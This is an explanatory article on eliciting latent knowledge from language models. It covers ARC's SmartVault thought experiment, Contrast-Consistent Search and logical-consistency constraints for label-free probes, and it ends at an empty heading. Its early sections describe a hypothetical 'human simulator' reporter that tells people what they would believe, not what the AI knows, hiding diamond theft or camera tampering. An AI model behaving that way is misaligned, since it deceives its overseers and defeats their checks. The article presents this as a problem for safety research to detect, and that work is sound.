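# Eliciting what a language model knows when the answer is not yes or no

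## The problem of latent knowledge and the yes-no method

A language model is a neural network that predicts text, and to do this well it must learn a lot about the world. Some of this information never appears in its answers. A model may repeat a popular misconception because it is common in the training text, or give the kind of wrong answer that human raters liked. Latent knowledge is information that a model holds internally but may not state when asked. Research on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) aims to extract this information, often from the numbers the model computes while producing an answer.

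The obvious first method is to ask the model. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page of the research group EleutherAI, explains that this can fail because people often say false things, so the most likely continuation of a text is not always true. Further training on human ratings can make models even less truthful unless developers take steps to prevent it. People can notice false answers when they are able to check them, so the problem is hardest when a model has information its users lack.

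### Two kinds of reporter

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), then led by Paul Christiano, posed the general problem in December 2021. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, where an AI system operates many locks and machines to protect a diamond. The system uses a predictor, a model that takes in the camera's view and a proposed sequence of actions and outputs what the camera will show next. A search procedure goes through many action sequences and picks one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good. Yet the predictor can forecast that video correctly only if its computation somehow takes the swap or the tampering into account.

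The developers attach a reporter, an extra output that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They train it on simple scenes, where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer truthfully on scenes where they are not. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training cannot distinguish. The *direct translator* translates the predictor's internal representation of the scene into human terms. The *human simulator* uses only the video and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would believe. On the simple scenes, both give the same answers and have the same training loss. On a scene with undetectable tampering, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is there. Mistakes in the training labels make training more likely to produce the simulator, because it reproduces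 the mistakes and so fits the data better.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works with worst cases, so it rejects any proposal that fails in even one plausible scenario. Early in 2022 it ran a contest for solutions, received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. Some entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because two worlds with identical video get the same answer from the human simulator but may get different ones from the direct translator. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a reporter uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the worlds that a person would think compatible with the video. Its answers would vary a lot without reporting anything the predictor knows. A constraint on answers is useful only to the extent that truthful reporters meet it and untruthful ones don't, and the same test applies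 to the practical methods that came later. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), on training models under several grades of oversight, still explains the problem using the human simulator and the direct translator.

### Hidden states and probes

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the hidden state or activation. In the notation of *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025), the hidden states of a text of n tokens at one layer form a table with n rows and d columns, where d is the length of each vector, typically in the thousands.

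A probe is a small classifier or regressor that takes such a vector and outputs some property of the text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. *How GPT learns layer by layer* used linear probes with 64 outputs, one for each square, to read an Othello board from a model of the game. Training a probe changes only the probe's weights, not the model's.

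Researchers train a supervised probe by collecting examples with known answers and fitting the probe's weights to reproduce those answers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that this method can find only concepts that people have already defined precisely enough to label. On questions that nobody can check, labels are either unavailable or contain the judges' own mistakes, so a supervised probe has much the same problem as ARC's reporter.

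A label-free probe is trained on examples without answers, so something else has to single out the right property. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) explains that a supervised probe needs the property to be somewhere in the hidden states, while a label-free probe trained on paired texts needs it to be the most salient difference between the two texts. If either kind of probe succeeds, the information is present. But in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that a probe may well read information the model never uses when it forms its answer.

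### Contrast-Consistent Search, step by step

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), the best-known label-free probe. Instead of labels, CCS uses the logical fact that a clear-cut claim and its negation have opposite truth values. Few other properties of a text reverse when it is negated.

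The method starts from contrast pairs. Researchers complete a yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", once with "Yes" and once with "No". One of the two texts is true, but the method uses no labels showing which. The researchers run the model on both texts and keep the hidden state of the last token of each.

The next step is to normalise the vectors. The two texts in a pair differ in their last word as well as their truth, and before any correction the last word probably accounts for most of the difference between their vectors, so a probe would detect it first. Burns and colleagues therefore subtract the average "yes" vector from each "yes" vector, and the average "no" vector from each "no" vector. The two groups then no longer form separate clusters, and they hope the remaining difference within a pair has mainly to do with truth.

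The probe then gives each vector x a score, θ·x + b, where θ is the list of weights and b a constant. A sigmoid function squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1, and the result stands for the probability that the text is true. Write p⁺ for the output on the "yes" text and p⁻ for the output on the "no" text. Training looks for the θ and b that minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

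consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The confidence loss is zero when at least one of them is zero, which means that the probe has ruled that answer out completely. Suppose the outputs are 0.8 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no". The consistency loss is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.3² = 0.09, for a sum of 0.10. To get a single answer, the method averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, here 0.8 and 0.7, and the resulting 0.75 counts as a "yes" because it is above one half. Other outputs give these losses:

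| Output for "yes" | Output for "no" | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The loss needs both terms because a probe can minimize either one without telling texts apart. Outputting 0.5 for every text makes the consistency term zero, and outputting 0 for every text makes the confidence term zero, even though it marks both answers to every question as false. Neither probe has zero loss when the terms are added. The lowest loss for a probe with a constant output is 0.20, reached at an output of 0.4, so a probe must distinguish between texts to get a much lower loss.

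Later experiments complicate this account of the two terms. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) removed each term in turn on Llama-2-7b, a 2023 model from Meta. On IMDB film reviews, accuracy was 87% with both terms, 81% with only the confidence term and 60% with only the consistency term. On a set of statements about cities, it was 99%, 98% and 70%. Their probes had no constant b, and on centred data such a probe cannot output a low number for every text, which would explain why the confidence term did so well alone. But the consistency term still did poorly when they blocked the all-0.5 solution by other means. They suggest that the confidence term pulls the probe towards directions in which the hidden states vary a lot, and that truth is often one of those directions in contrast pairs. If so, much of CCS's success comes from how strongly truth stands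 out in the chosen data, and less of it comes from logical consistency than the name suggests.

### Which end means true

The last two rows of the table have the same loss. Multiplying θ and b by −1 turns every output p into 1 − p, so a probe that is right about every question becomes wrong about every question. The loss stays the same as long as the outputs in each pair add up to one. The flip lowers the loss for a pair that adds up to more than one and raises it for a pair that adds up to less. In the example, 0.8 and 0.3 become 0.2 and 0.7, and the loss falls from 0.10 to 0.05. Neither effect depends on which answer is true. Because of this sign ambiguity, CCS sorts answers into two groups without identifying which group is the true one.

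Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the answer key and reported the better one. They also sketch a way to do without the key, which starts with two statements that the probe has put into different groups. One is true and the other false, so the claim that both are true must be false, and the group that this combined claim falls into is the false one. This works in principle, provided that the model can evaluate an "and". Two later evaluations still used the key. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports the better of the two directions, and Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, chose the direction with the higher AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random true item above a random false one. Choosing the direction takes only one bit of information, but nobody has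 that bit for questions that people cannot check.

Fixing the sign would not solve ARC's problem. A human judge who believes that the diamond is on its pedestal also disbelieves that it is gone, so the judge's beliefs satisfy negation consistency as well as the truth does. Later work proved that arbitrary features can satisfy it too. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that ARC treats elicitation as a worst-case theoretical problem, whereas they treat it as an empirical one on which current models allow some progress.

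### The results of 2022

The original experiments covered six models and ten datasets, including sentiment and topic classification, story completion and common-sense questions. One model, T0, had been trained on nine of the ten datasets, so the averages exclude it. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy on the other five models. A supervised probe averaged 83.7%, and the models' own answers averaged 67.2% after an adjustment that made both answers equally frequent.

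Two further experiments bear more directly on latent knowledge. The first put a list of absurd questions and answers before the real question. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A list with correct answers had much the same effect, so the absurd list may have only confused the model. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model knew the right answers when it gave wrong ones. In the second experiment, Burns and colleagues used DeBERTa, a model trained to fill in masked words, in a way that should make its outputs nearly meaningless. CCS classified Amazon reviews with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 71.6% from the outputs. This is better evidence that hidden states can hold more information than the outputs show, though here the information was only whether a review is favourable, which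 any reader can tell.

CCS has since looked weaker. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* measured its accuracy at 67% on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), 63% on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and 53% on Alpaca (comparisons between replies). The paper's own method, which searches for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another, reached 77%, 91% and 68%. Even the CCS figures are generous, because they come from the best layer and the better direction.

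### Turning an open question into a yes-no question

All of this concerns questions with two possible answers, but most questions have more, including the one in ARC's own example about where a diamond is. A person may think of the diamond as inside the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country, while the predictor may separately represent what is at each point in space. An honest reporter has to translate the predictor's description into the person's.

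The yes-no method seems to cover every question that has an answer, because one can propose an answer and ask whether it is true. Burns and colleagues note that CCS needs only two mutually exclusive answers and extends easily to judging statements. They turned all their datasets into two-way choices, including DBpedia-14, which has fourteen topics. Canavan and colleagues put claims into the form "Is [claim] true?" and append "Yes" or "No". They applied such pairs to whole written solutions of GSM8K problems, whose answers are numbers.

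The yes-no method covers open-ended questions only once somebody has supplied candidate answers. For each problem, Canavan and colleagues had one correct and one incorrect solution written by language models. For a question that people cannot answer, the right answer may not be on the list. A list written by people contains only what they can think of, while one written by the model depends on what the model is disposed to say, and reading hidden states was meant to avoid that dependence. If the right answer is missing, even a perfect probe can only reject every candidate.

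The loss also treats each candidate answer separately. If a model is asked whether the capital of Australia is Sydney, and separately whether it is Canberra, a probe could output 0.9 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no" both times. Each pair is perfectly consistent and fairly confident, but the two results contradict each other. Probes that handle several options at once can link the candidates. Longer lists also make the data less balanced. With ten candidates and one right answer, nine tenths of the correct replies are "no", whereas Burns and colleagues balanced their data and Canavan and colleagues describe CCS as designed for balanced training sets.

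Long claims are harder still, because a "no" does not show where the error is. A passage that makes ten independent statements can be false in 1,023 ways, and "no" is the right answer to all of them, whether one detail is wrong or the whole passage is invented. The method also needs the model to have worked out the truth of the entire passage by the last token. Burns and colleagues assume that the model can evaluate the input and actually does so while reading it, but they write that it is unclear when these conditions hold. Both are presumably less likely to hold for longer passages. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* adds that even CCS requires data with clear positive and negative cases, and a mostly correct essay does not fit clearly into either group.

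A numerical answer has no single opposite. If a region's unemployment rate is 5.2%, then "5.1%" and "50%" are both false, and a yes-no probe treats them alike although one is nearly right. Threshold questions such as "Is the rate above 5%?" help somewhat because they have a clear negation. Ten of them, each halving the remaining range, would locate a percentage to within a tenth of a point. But the answers must be consistent, since a rate above 6% is also above 5%, and the CCS loss does not enforce this. A supervised probe can output the number directly. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) fitted a linear model to hidden states with a few dozen labelled examples, and its estimates of economic statistics were often more accurate than the figures the language models gave in text, particularly for less common statistics.

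## Theory: constraints that can take the place of negation

Negation helps a label-free probe because a claim and its negation are known to have opposite truth values even when it isn't known which one is true. Other relations between claims can be known in the same way. For example, if Algeria is larger than Sudan and Sudan is larger than Libya, then Algeria is larger than Libya. Any such relation can serve as a constraint. Researchers write a group of related claims, the probe outputs a probability p for each, and the loss rises when the outputs violate the relation.

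There are 2ⁿ ways to mark n claims true or false, and a constraint admits only some of them. The share it admits is a rough measure of the constraint's strength. The smaller the share, the less likely it is that an unrelated property of the texts will satisfy the constraint by chance. For the two texts of a contrast pair, negation consistency admits two of the four patterns.

### Exactly one true option

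The closest relative of negation consistency applies to multiple-choice questions. If the options exclude one another and cover every possibility, exactly one is true, so their probabilities must sum to one:

p(A₁) + p(A₂) + … + p(Aₙ) = 1

When exactly one option is correct, the probabilities a probe gives to the options should sum to 1. With two options, this rule is the same as negation consistency. With more, it penalises a probe that gives 0.9 to both Sydney and Canberra as the capital of Australia, since the sum is at least 1.8 and the squared difference from 1 is at least 0.64. Four options can be labelled true or false in 16 ways, and the rule allows only the four in which exactly one option is true.

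The sum alone has an uninformative solution, which is to give each of four options 0.25. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs*, saw their probe's outputs drift towards such uniform values and added a second term, the entropy of the outputs:

H = −Σ qₖ log qₖ, where qₖ = p(Aₖ) / (p(A₁) + … + p(Aₙ))

Entropy is about 1.39 nats when four options are equally probable and zero when one option has all the probability, so minimising it discourages equal outputs, as the confidence loss does in CCS.

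The rule holds only if the right answer is on the list. Wang and colleagues build the list by sampling several solutions to a problem and treating the distinct final answers as the options. With ten samples from a Qwen2.5 model, the list included the right answer for 91% of GSM8K problems. On the remaining problems, the rule pushes the probe to classify some wrong answer as true. A weaker rule for incomplete lists is that the sum must not exceed one, but a probe that rejects every option always satisfies it.

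### Comparisons and rankings

To rank items, one can ask about every pair. Write p(A > B) for the probability that A is larger than B. If ties are impossible, two rules apply, asymmetry and transitivity:

p(A > B) + p(B > A) = 1

p(A > C) ≥ p(A > B) + p(B > C) − 1

The second constraint follows from adding the probabilities that each comparison is false. If A > B and B > C each have probability 0.9, the probability that at least one is false is at most 0.2, so A > C must have probability at least 0.8.

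Asymmetry is negation consistency applied to a pair, so Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues (2023) could reuse the CCS loss for it in *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models*. One list provides plenty of training data: eight items give 28 pairs, or 56 if both orders count. But they note that pairwise methods can produce a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Transitivity rules out these circles, and the share of answer patterns it excludes grows quickly with the length of the list. Three items have eight possible patterns of pairwise answers, two of them circular. Four items have six pairs and so 64 patterns, but only 24 orderings. Ten items have 45 pairs and about 35 trillion patterns, but only 3.6 million orderings.

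Stoehr and colleagues also tried giving the model one item at a time, in sentences such as "The size of China is …", and assigning each item a single score. Sorting items by score always gives a transitive ranking, whether the direction in the hidden states that produces the scores represents size, wealth or how often a name appears in print. Transitivity therefore helps to find the right direction only when the probe judges pairs separately, so that its judgments could contradict one another.

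### Numerical thresholds

For a quantity X, researchers can ask whether it is more than 10, more than 20, and so on. Whatever exceeds 20 also exceeds 10, so the probabilities must not rise as the threshold does:

p(X > 10) ≥ p(X > 20) ≥ p(X > 30) ≥ …

If X is 34 and a model is asked whether X exceeds each of the thresholds 10, 20, ..., 100, the correct answers are yes for the first three and no for the other seven. Ten yes-or-no answers can form 1,024 patterns, but only 11 are monotone, because monotone patterns can differ only in where yes changes to no. In general, n + 1 of the 2ⁿ possible patterns for n thresholds are monotone, which makes monotonicity one of the most restrictive rules available for a single question.

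Monotonicity is also the exactly-one-true constraint in another form. Ten thresholds divide the number line into eleven intervals, and X lies in exactly one of them. The difference p(X > 10) − p(X > 20) is the probability that X lies between 10 and 20, and monotonicity means that no interval has a negative probability. A probe that satisfies monotonicity therefore outputs a whole distribution over values. But a probe that answers "yes" to every threshold also satisfies it, so the data must include quantities that fall at different places along the scale.

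Stoehr and colleagues built this rule into a probe for rankings. The probe uses the same weights θ for every threshold k but a separate constant bₖ for each. The constants decrease with k, so the outputs σ(θ·x + bₖ) do too, where σ is the sigmoid function. Rank 3 out of 4 becomes the string 1, 1, 1, 0. If four items occupy four different ranks, all four pass the first threshold, three the second, two the third and one the fourth, so the loss pushes the totals for the thresholds towards 4, 3, 2 and 1. There are 256 ways to assign ranks to four items if ranks can repeat, but only the 24 orderings meet these totals.

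Time can serve as the threshold for quantities that only move in one direction, such as a world record. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) includes a monotonicity check of this kind on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using 50 questions that each ask for predictions for five different years between 2025 and 2040.

### "And", "or" and entailment

Some claims have no scale or list of options but still bear on one another. If A entails B, as "Rex is a dog" entails "Rex is a mammal", then B is at least as probable as A:

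p(A) ≤ p(B)

This admits three of four patterns and is the weakest rule here. Joining claims with "and" (a conjunction) or "or" (a disjunction) gives more:

max(0, p(A) + p(B) − 1) ≤ p(A and B) ≤ min(p(A), p(B))

p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B) − p(A and B)

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) lists ten rules for testing forecasts, including equivalent rules and rules for conditional claims, such as p(A) · p(B given A) = p(A and B). There are 16 ways to assign true or false to two claims A and B, their conjunction and their disjunction. Four of these are admissible, one for each combination of truth values for A and B.

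The probabilities of A and B limit the probability of "A and B" to a range, but don't fix its value. The post *CCS on compound sentences* suggests adding the term (p(A and B) − p(A) · p(B))² to the CCS loss. For p(A) = 0.7 and p(B) = 0.6, this makes the target 0.42, which is right if the two claims are independent. If B entails A, the correct value is 0.6, and the loss would penalise a truthful probe. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives three standard ways to turn "and" into arithmetic, which here produce 0.42, 0.6 and 0.3. The last two are the ends of the permitted range. A loss that is zero between 0.3 and 0.6 and positive outside makes no assumption about independence, but it constrains the probe less.

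In notes on possible follow-up work, Burns, first author on the CCS paper, at first doubted that these rules could make the confidence term unnecessary, but later thought they had a reasonable chance of doing so. The rules do exclude a probe that outputs 0.5 for every text, because the probabilities of "A and B" and "A and not B" must add up to p(A), and 0.5 plus 0.5 is not 0.5. But a probe could detect the connecting word and output 0.5 for simple claims, 0.25 for every "and" and 0.75 for every "or". Those numbers satisfy all the rules just given without distinguishing true claims from false ones, so some pressure towards confident outputs still seems necessary.

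### Paraphrases

Two sentences with the same meaning must have the same probability:

p(A) = p(A′)

The rule applies to any claim that can be reworded. It is useful for excluding properties tied to wording, but on its own it is easy to satisfy with a probe that outputs the same number for everything. Wang and colleagues use a related rule that requires equal scores for all solutions that end in the same final answer.

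A theorem in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) shows why a language model might represent such properties. Suppose half the training texts come from authors who assert a claim and half from authors who deny it, and the two groups write in somewhat different styles. A model that predicts this text perfectly will use style as evidence about the author. It may give the claim a probability of 0.6 in one wording and 0.4 in another, and more training on the same kind of text won't change that. In this case, a probe that reads what the likely author would assert breaks the paraphrase rule, but one that reads what a human judge would believe doesn't have to, because the judge's belief can stay the same when the wording changes.

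### The probability axioms as the general case

All of these rules follow from the axioms of probability. A possible world is a complete assignment of true and false that the logical relations allow. A set of probabilities is coherent if it is a weighted average of the possible worlds, with non-negative weights that sum to one. For three exclusive and exhaustive options, the worlds are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and their weighted averages are exactly the triples of non-negative numbers that sum to one. The monotone patterns, the orderings and the rows of a truth table are also lists of possible worlds.

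The statistician Bruno de Finetti gave an equivalent test based on betting. Each probability becomes the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true, and a bettor can buy or sell tickets at that price. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit in every possible world. De Finetti proved that a finite set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no Dutch book against it exists. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall in a share price, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to either of the two. A bettor buys the first two tickets for a total of 0.7833 and sells the third for 0.8167. The payouts cancel whatever the share does, so the bettor keeps 0.0334.

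The largest guaranteed profit per unit staked measures how incoherent the numbers are. Here it is 0.0111, a third of the gain, because the bettor trades three tickets. It also equals the smallest adjustment that makes the numbers coherent. Raising the first two probabilities by 0.0111 each and lowering the third by the same amount makes them add up. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes the same quantity as a training penalty. It needs no answer key and can be computed with linear programming, a standard optimisation method. Because the converse of de Finetti's theorem also holds, probabilities that allow no guaranteed profit contain no violation that another coherence test could find.

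In practice, researchers cannot impose the full requirement on a large set of arbitrarily related claims, because checking it is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. Dragonevskiy therefore orders the constraints by the number of claims they involve. Negation and paraphrase involve two, while conjunction and transitivity involve three. Checks up to any fixed size stay manageable, but they can miss larger contradictions. For example, three mutually exclusive events with probability 0.5 each pass every check on pairs, because no pair's probabilities sum to more than 1, but all three sum to 1.5.

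The size of a violation also depends on the measure. CCS's consistency loss is 0.01 for the pair 0.5 and 0.6 and for the pair 0.89 and 0.01, because each pair's sum differs from one by 0.1. Paleka and colleagues find it counterintuitive to treat such pairs equally and use a logarithmic measure that is more sensitive near 0 and 1. By their formula, the first pair scores about 0.01 and the second about 0.06.

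Coherence improves accuracy, though the guaranteed gain may be small. Dragonevskiy extends an older result that moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent ones reduces their squared error in every possible world. If a model outputs 0.8 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no", the nearest coherent pair is 0.75 and 0.25, which CCS gets by averaging. The squared error falls from 0.13 to 0.125 if the answer is yes, and from 1.13 to 1.125 if it is no. The gain is 0.005 either way, while the difference between being right and being wrong is 1. Coherence alone does not affect that larger difference. As Andrews and Sarkar point out, a forecaster who is certain that all shares will rise by exactly 150% is coherent.

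### What the constraints rule out

The table gives the count for each kind of group. Its last column shows how many admissible patterns remain admissible after swapping "true" and "false" throughout.

| Group of claims | Patterns | Admissible | Still admissible after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| A claim and its paraphrase | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| A claim and another that it entails | 4 | 3 | 2 |
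| Two claims, their "and" and their "or" | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| Ten thresholds on one quantity | 1,024 | 11 | 2 |
| Four exclusive and exhaustive options | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| All pairwise comparisons of four items | 64 | 24 | 24 |

Even the restrictive rules leave many possible labellings when the questions are unrelated. A hundred independent four-option questions contain 400 claims, which can be labelled true or false in 2⁴⁰⁰ ways. Requiring exactly one true option per question rules out nearly all of these but still leaves 4¹⁰⁰, about 10⁶⁰, of which one is correct. Marking the first option true every time also satisfies the constraint. Only relations between the questions, or how the model's hidden states are arranged, can narrow the set further.

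### Which constraints fix the sign

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) uses the term "truth-disambiguation" for deciding which of a probe's two groups is the true one. CCS does not determine which, because two probabilities that sum to one still sum to one if true and false are swapped and every p becomes 1 − p.

With n options, the sum after the swap is n − 1, which equals one only when n is two. With three options, for example, the swapped probe marks two as true. Its squared penalty is (n − 2)², which is 1 for three options and 4 for four. The exactly-one-true constraint therefore gives a correct probe a lower loss than its mirror image, so nobody has to supply the missing bit.

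The constraint still allows a related error, in which the probe marks only the least plausible option as true. Suppose a probe gives Canberra a high score as the capital of Australia, Sydney a middling one and Paris a low one. Reversing the weights θ puts Paris on top, and with a suitable constant b the reversed probe marks only Paris as true. Whether this error can occur depends on the choice of wrong options. It can occur when one wrong option stands out from the others as clearly as the right one does. If the wrong options are about equally implausible, the reversed probe scores them alike and cannot mark only one as true.

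Thresholds also break the symmetry between true and false. If the answers for thresholds rising from 10 to 30 are "yes, yes, no", swapping them gives "no, no, yes", which would mean that X exceeds 30 but not 10. The swap produces no contradiction if X lies above every threshold or below all of them. Entailment also breaks the symmetry, provided that the data include cases where the conclusion is true and the premise is false. For example, if Rex is a cat, a swapped probe would label "Rex is a dog" true and "Rex is a mammal" false.

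The conjunction test that Burns and colleagues sketched works because swapping true and false in effect turns "and" into "or". If only one of two claims, A and B, is true, the swapped probe marks "A and B" true even though it marks one of the claims false. Their version also covers disjunctions, since "A or B" must fall into the true group when only one claim is true. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, 2023), a workshop paper on improving CCS, took up the idea and used conjunctive logic to make the method fully unsupervised.

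Such a method depends on the probe classifying compound sentences correctly. In *CCS on compound sentences*, a CCS probe trained on single answers with Llama 3 70B classified 75% of conjunctions correctly but only 61% of disjunctions, compared with 57% and 55% for random probes. The accuracy on conjunctions may be good enough, because the sign is one bit and can be decided by a majority vote over many pairs. The majority will be right even if a quarter of the votes are wrong, but the vote fails if the errors are systematic, for example if the probe responds to the word "and" itself.

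Comparisons don't fix the sign, because "smaller than" satisfies the same laws as "larger than". Stoehr and colleagues note that their ranking probes, like CCS, have no preferred direction. One comparison with a known answer would fix it. For a probe that classifies sentences such as "China is larger than India" as true or false, adding four-option questions to the training data could also help, because the probe uses the same weights for both and the options fix the sign. This wouldn't help a probe that scores single items, since the ends of its scale mean large and small rather than true and false.

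### Why free-form claims are hardest

Suppose someone asks why a bridge collapsed. "A cable had corroded" and "the bridge was overloaded" may both be true, and one can always add another cause or describe the same one in more detail. The possible answers do not form a closed list of exclusive alternatives, so their probabilities need not sum to any particular value. They also do not lie on a scale where one could set thresholds. Constraints based on negation, paraphrase, entailment, "and" and "or" can still be used.

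All of these constraints require someone to establish how two sentences relate. For numerical thresholds, the relation follows from arithmetic. Andrews and Sarkar, for example, build their events from ranges of share returns, so the relations hold by construction. For free-form text, a person or a model has to judge. Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o write the related questions, then used another model call to reject those that did not fit, such as inexact negations. Ordinary words can also be ambiguous. *CCS on compound sentences* suggests that the poor results for "or" may arise because the word sometimes allows both alternatives and sometimes only one.

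Models that classify these relations can also be inconsistent. Li and colleagues tested a 2019 model that classified whether one sentence entails or contradicts another and scored about 90% on the standard test. They took unlabelled triples of sentences in which the model classified the first as entailing the second and the second as contradicting the third. The first must then contradict the third, but in about 46% of the triples the model did not classify that pair as a contradiction. Current models are much better at this, but every misclassified relation still adds a false rule to the training loss, which penalizes a truthful probe for breaking it.

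Human judges are reliable when the relation between two statements is visible in the wording, as with "the dose was 20 mg" and "the dose was 30 mg". But the relation often depends on facts. Whether "the tablets contain this compound" entails "the tablets are poisonous" depends on chemistry, and a judge who gets the chemistry wrong will introduce errors into the constraints, much as a mistaken labeller introduces them into the labels. Using the model under study as the judge would mean trusting a system whose answers are in doubt.

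The rules constrain longer passages even less. The probability that every statement in a passage is true is at least one minus the sum of their separate probabilities of being false. For ten statements at 0.95 each, the probability for the whole passage must be between 0.5 and 0.95. For a hundred statements at 0.99 each, the lower limit is zero, so a probe can give the passage any probability from 0 to 0.99 without breaking the rule for "and".

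## Theory: what the constraints leave undetermined

Negation consistency excludes any probe that gives a claim and its negation the same truth value. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proves that this constraint excludes little else. For any feature h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, a probe can output h for the "yes" text and 1 − h for the "no" text. Its consistency loss is zero because the two outputs add up to one, and its confidence loss is zero because one of the outputs is zero. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, even if h has nothing to do with the answer.

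For example, let h be 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest. "Is Paris in Spain?" has 14 letters and "Is Paris in France?" has 15, so this probe labels the first "yes" and the second "no". Both labels are wrong, but the CCS loss is zero on both questions.

A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers imperfect probes. As with the sign ambiguity, replacing each output p by 1 − p reverses the answer and leaves the consistency loss unchanged. Farquhar and colleagues use a symmetric confidence loss, which rewards outputs near 1 as well as near 0 and so does not change either:

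confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)²

For outputs of 0.8 and 0.3, this is 0.04 before and after the swap. The swap can be applied to each question separately, so it allows far more than reversing all the answers at once. A hundred questions have 2¹⁰⁰ possible answer keys, and for any probe and any key, another probe with the same loss gives the answers in that key.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but they don't show that training will find them. A linear probe can read only what the hidden states encode linearly, and a model is unlikely to encode whether a question has an even number of letters. Even so, the theorems mean that a low loss is no longer evidence that a probe detects truth. Which probe training finds depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure, and Farquhar and colleagues expect it to find the one that detects the most prominent feature.

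### Experiments with distracting features

They tested this on Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, and on two smaller models. In each condition, they trained 50 CCS probes from different random starting weights. They also used two standard methods that ignore consistency: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which data vary most, and k-means, which sorts data into clusters.

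The first experiment added "Banana" to the end of a random half of a set of film-review prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. The label-free methods were good at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones without these words, but adding them reduced accuracy on Chinchilla to 50%, the level of guessing. PCA and k-means separated the prompts by their final word instead, and many of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy.

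Few real datasets contain a feature like the one in the first experiment, so the second used an opinion. Each prompt described a fictional expert, Alice, whose answers everyone copies, and said that she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The label-free probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. A supervised probe could still predict the sentiment well, so the information was present but less prominent. In T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, the effect became clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's view several times.

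This doesn't quite show that the probes detect what Alice believes, because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, the feature may only track whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word at the end of the prompt. Their third experiment left her opinion on the new text unstated. In the prompt's worked examples, Alice named topics correctly except for texts about companies, which she mislabeled because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, while PCA and k-means mostly gave the right one. T5-FLAN-XXL did not show the effect, and Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, could not reproduce it on three other models. So there is good evidence that label-free probes detect prominent features of the text, but much weaker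 evidence that they detect a character's unstated beliefs.

Even harmless changes to the prompt can affect accuracy. On TruthfulQA, an instruction to interpret each question literally made the label-free methods more accurate on Chinchilla, but nobody could have known which prompt to prefer without an answer key. In *Discussion*, a forum post about the paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) put the chance that CCS will not directly help with alignment at over 95%, and the chance that label-free consistency methods in general will not at 70%. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found no newer method that reliably handled three difficulties, including features more prominent than truth.

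### The same problem with several options

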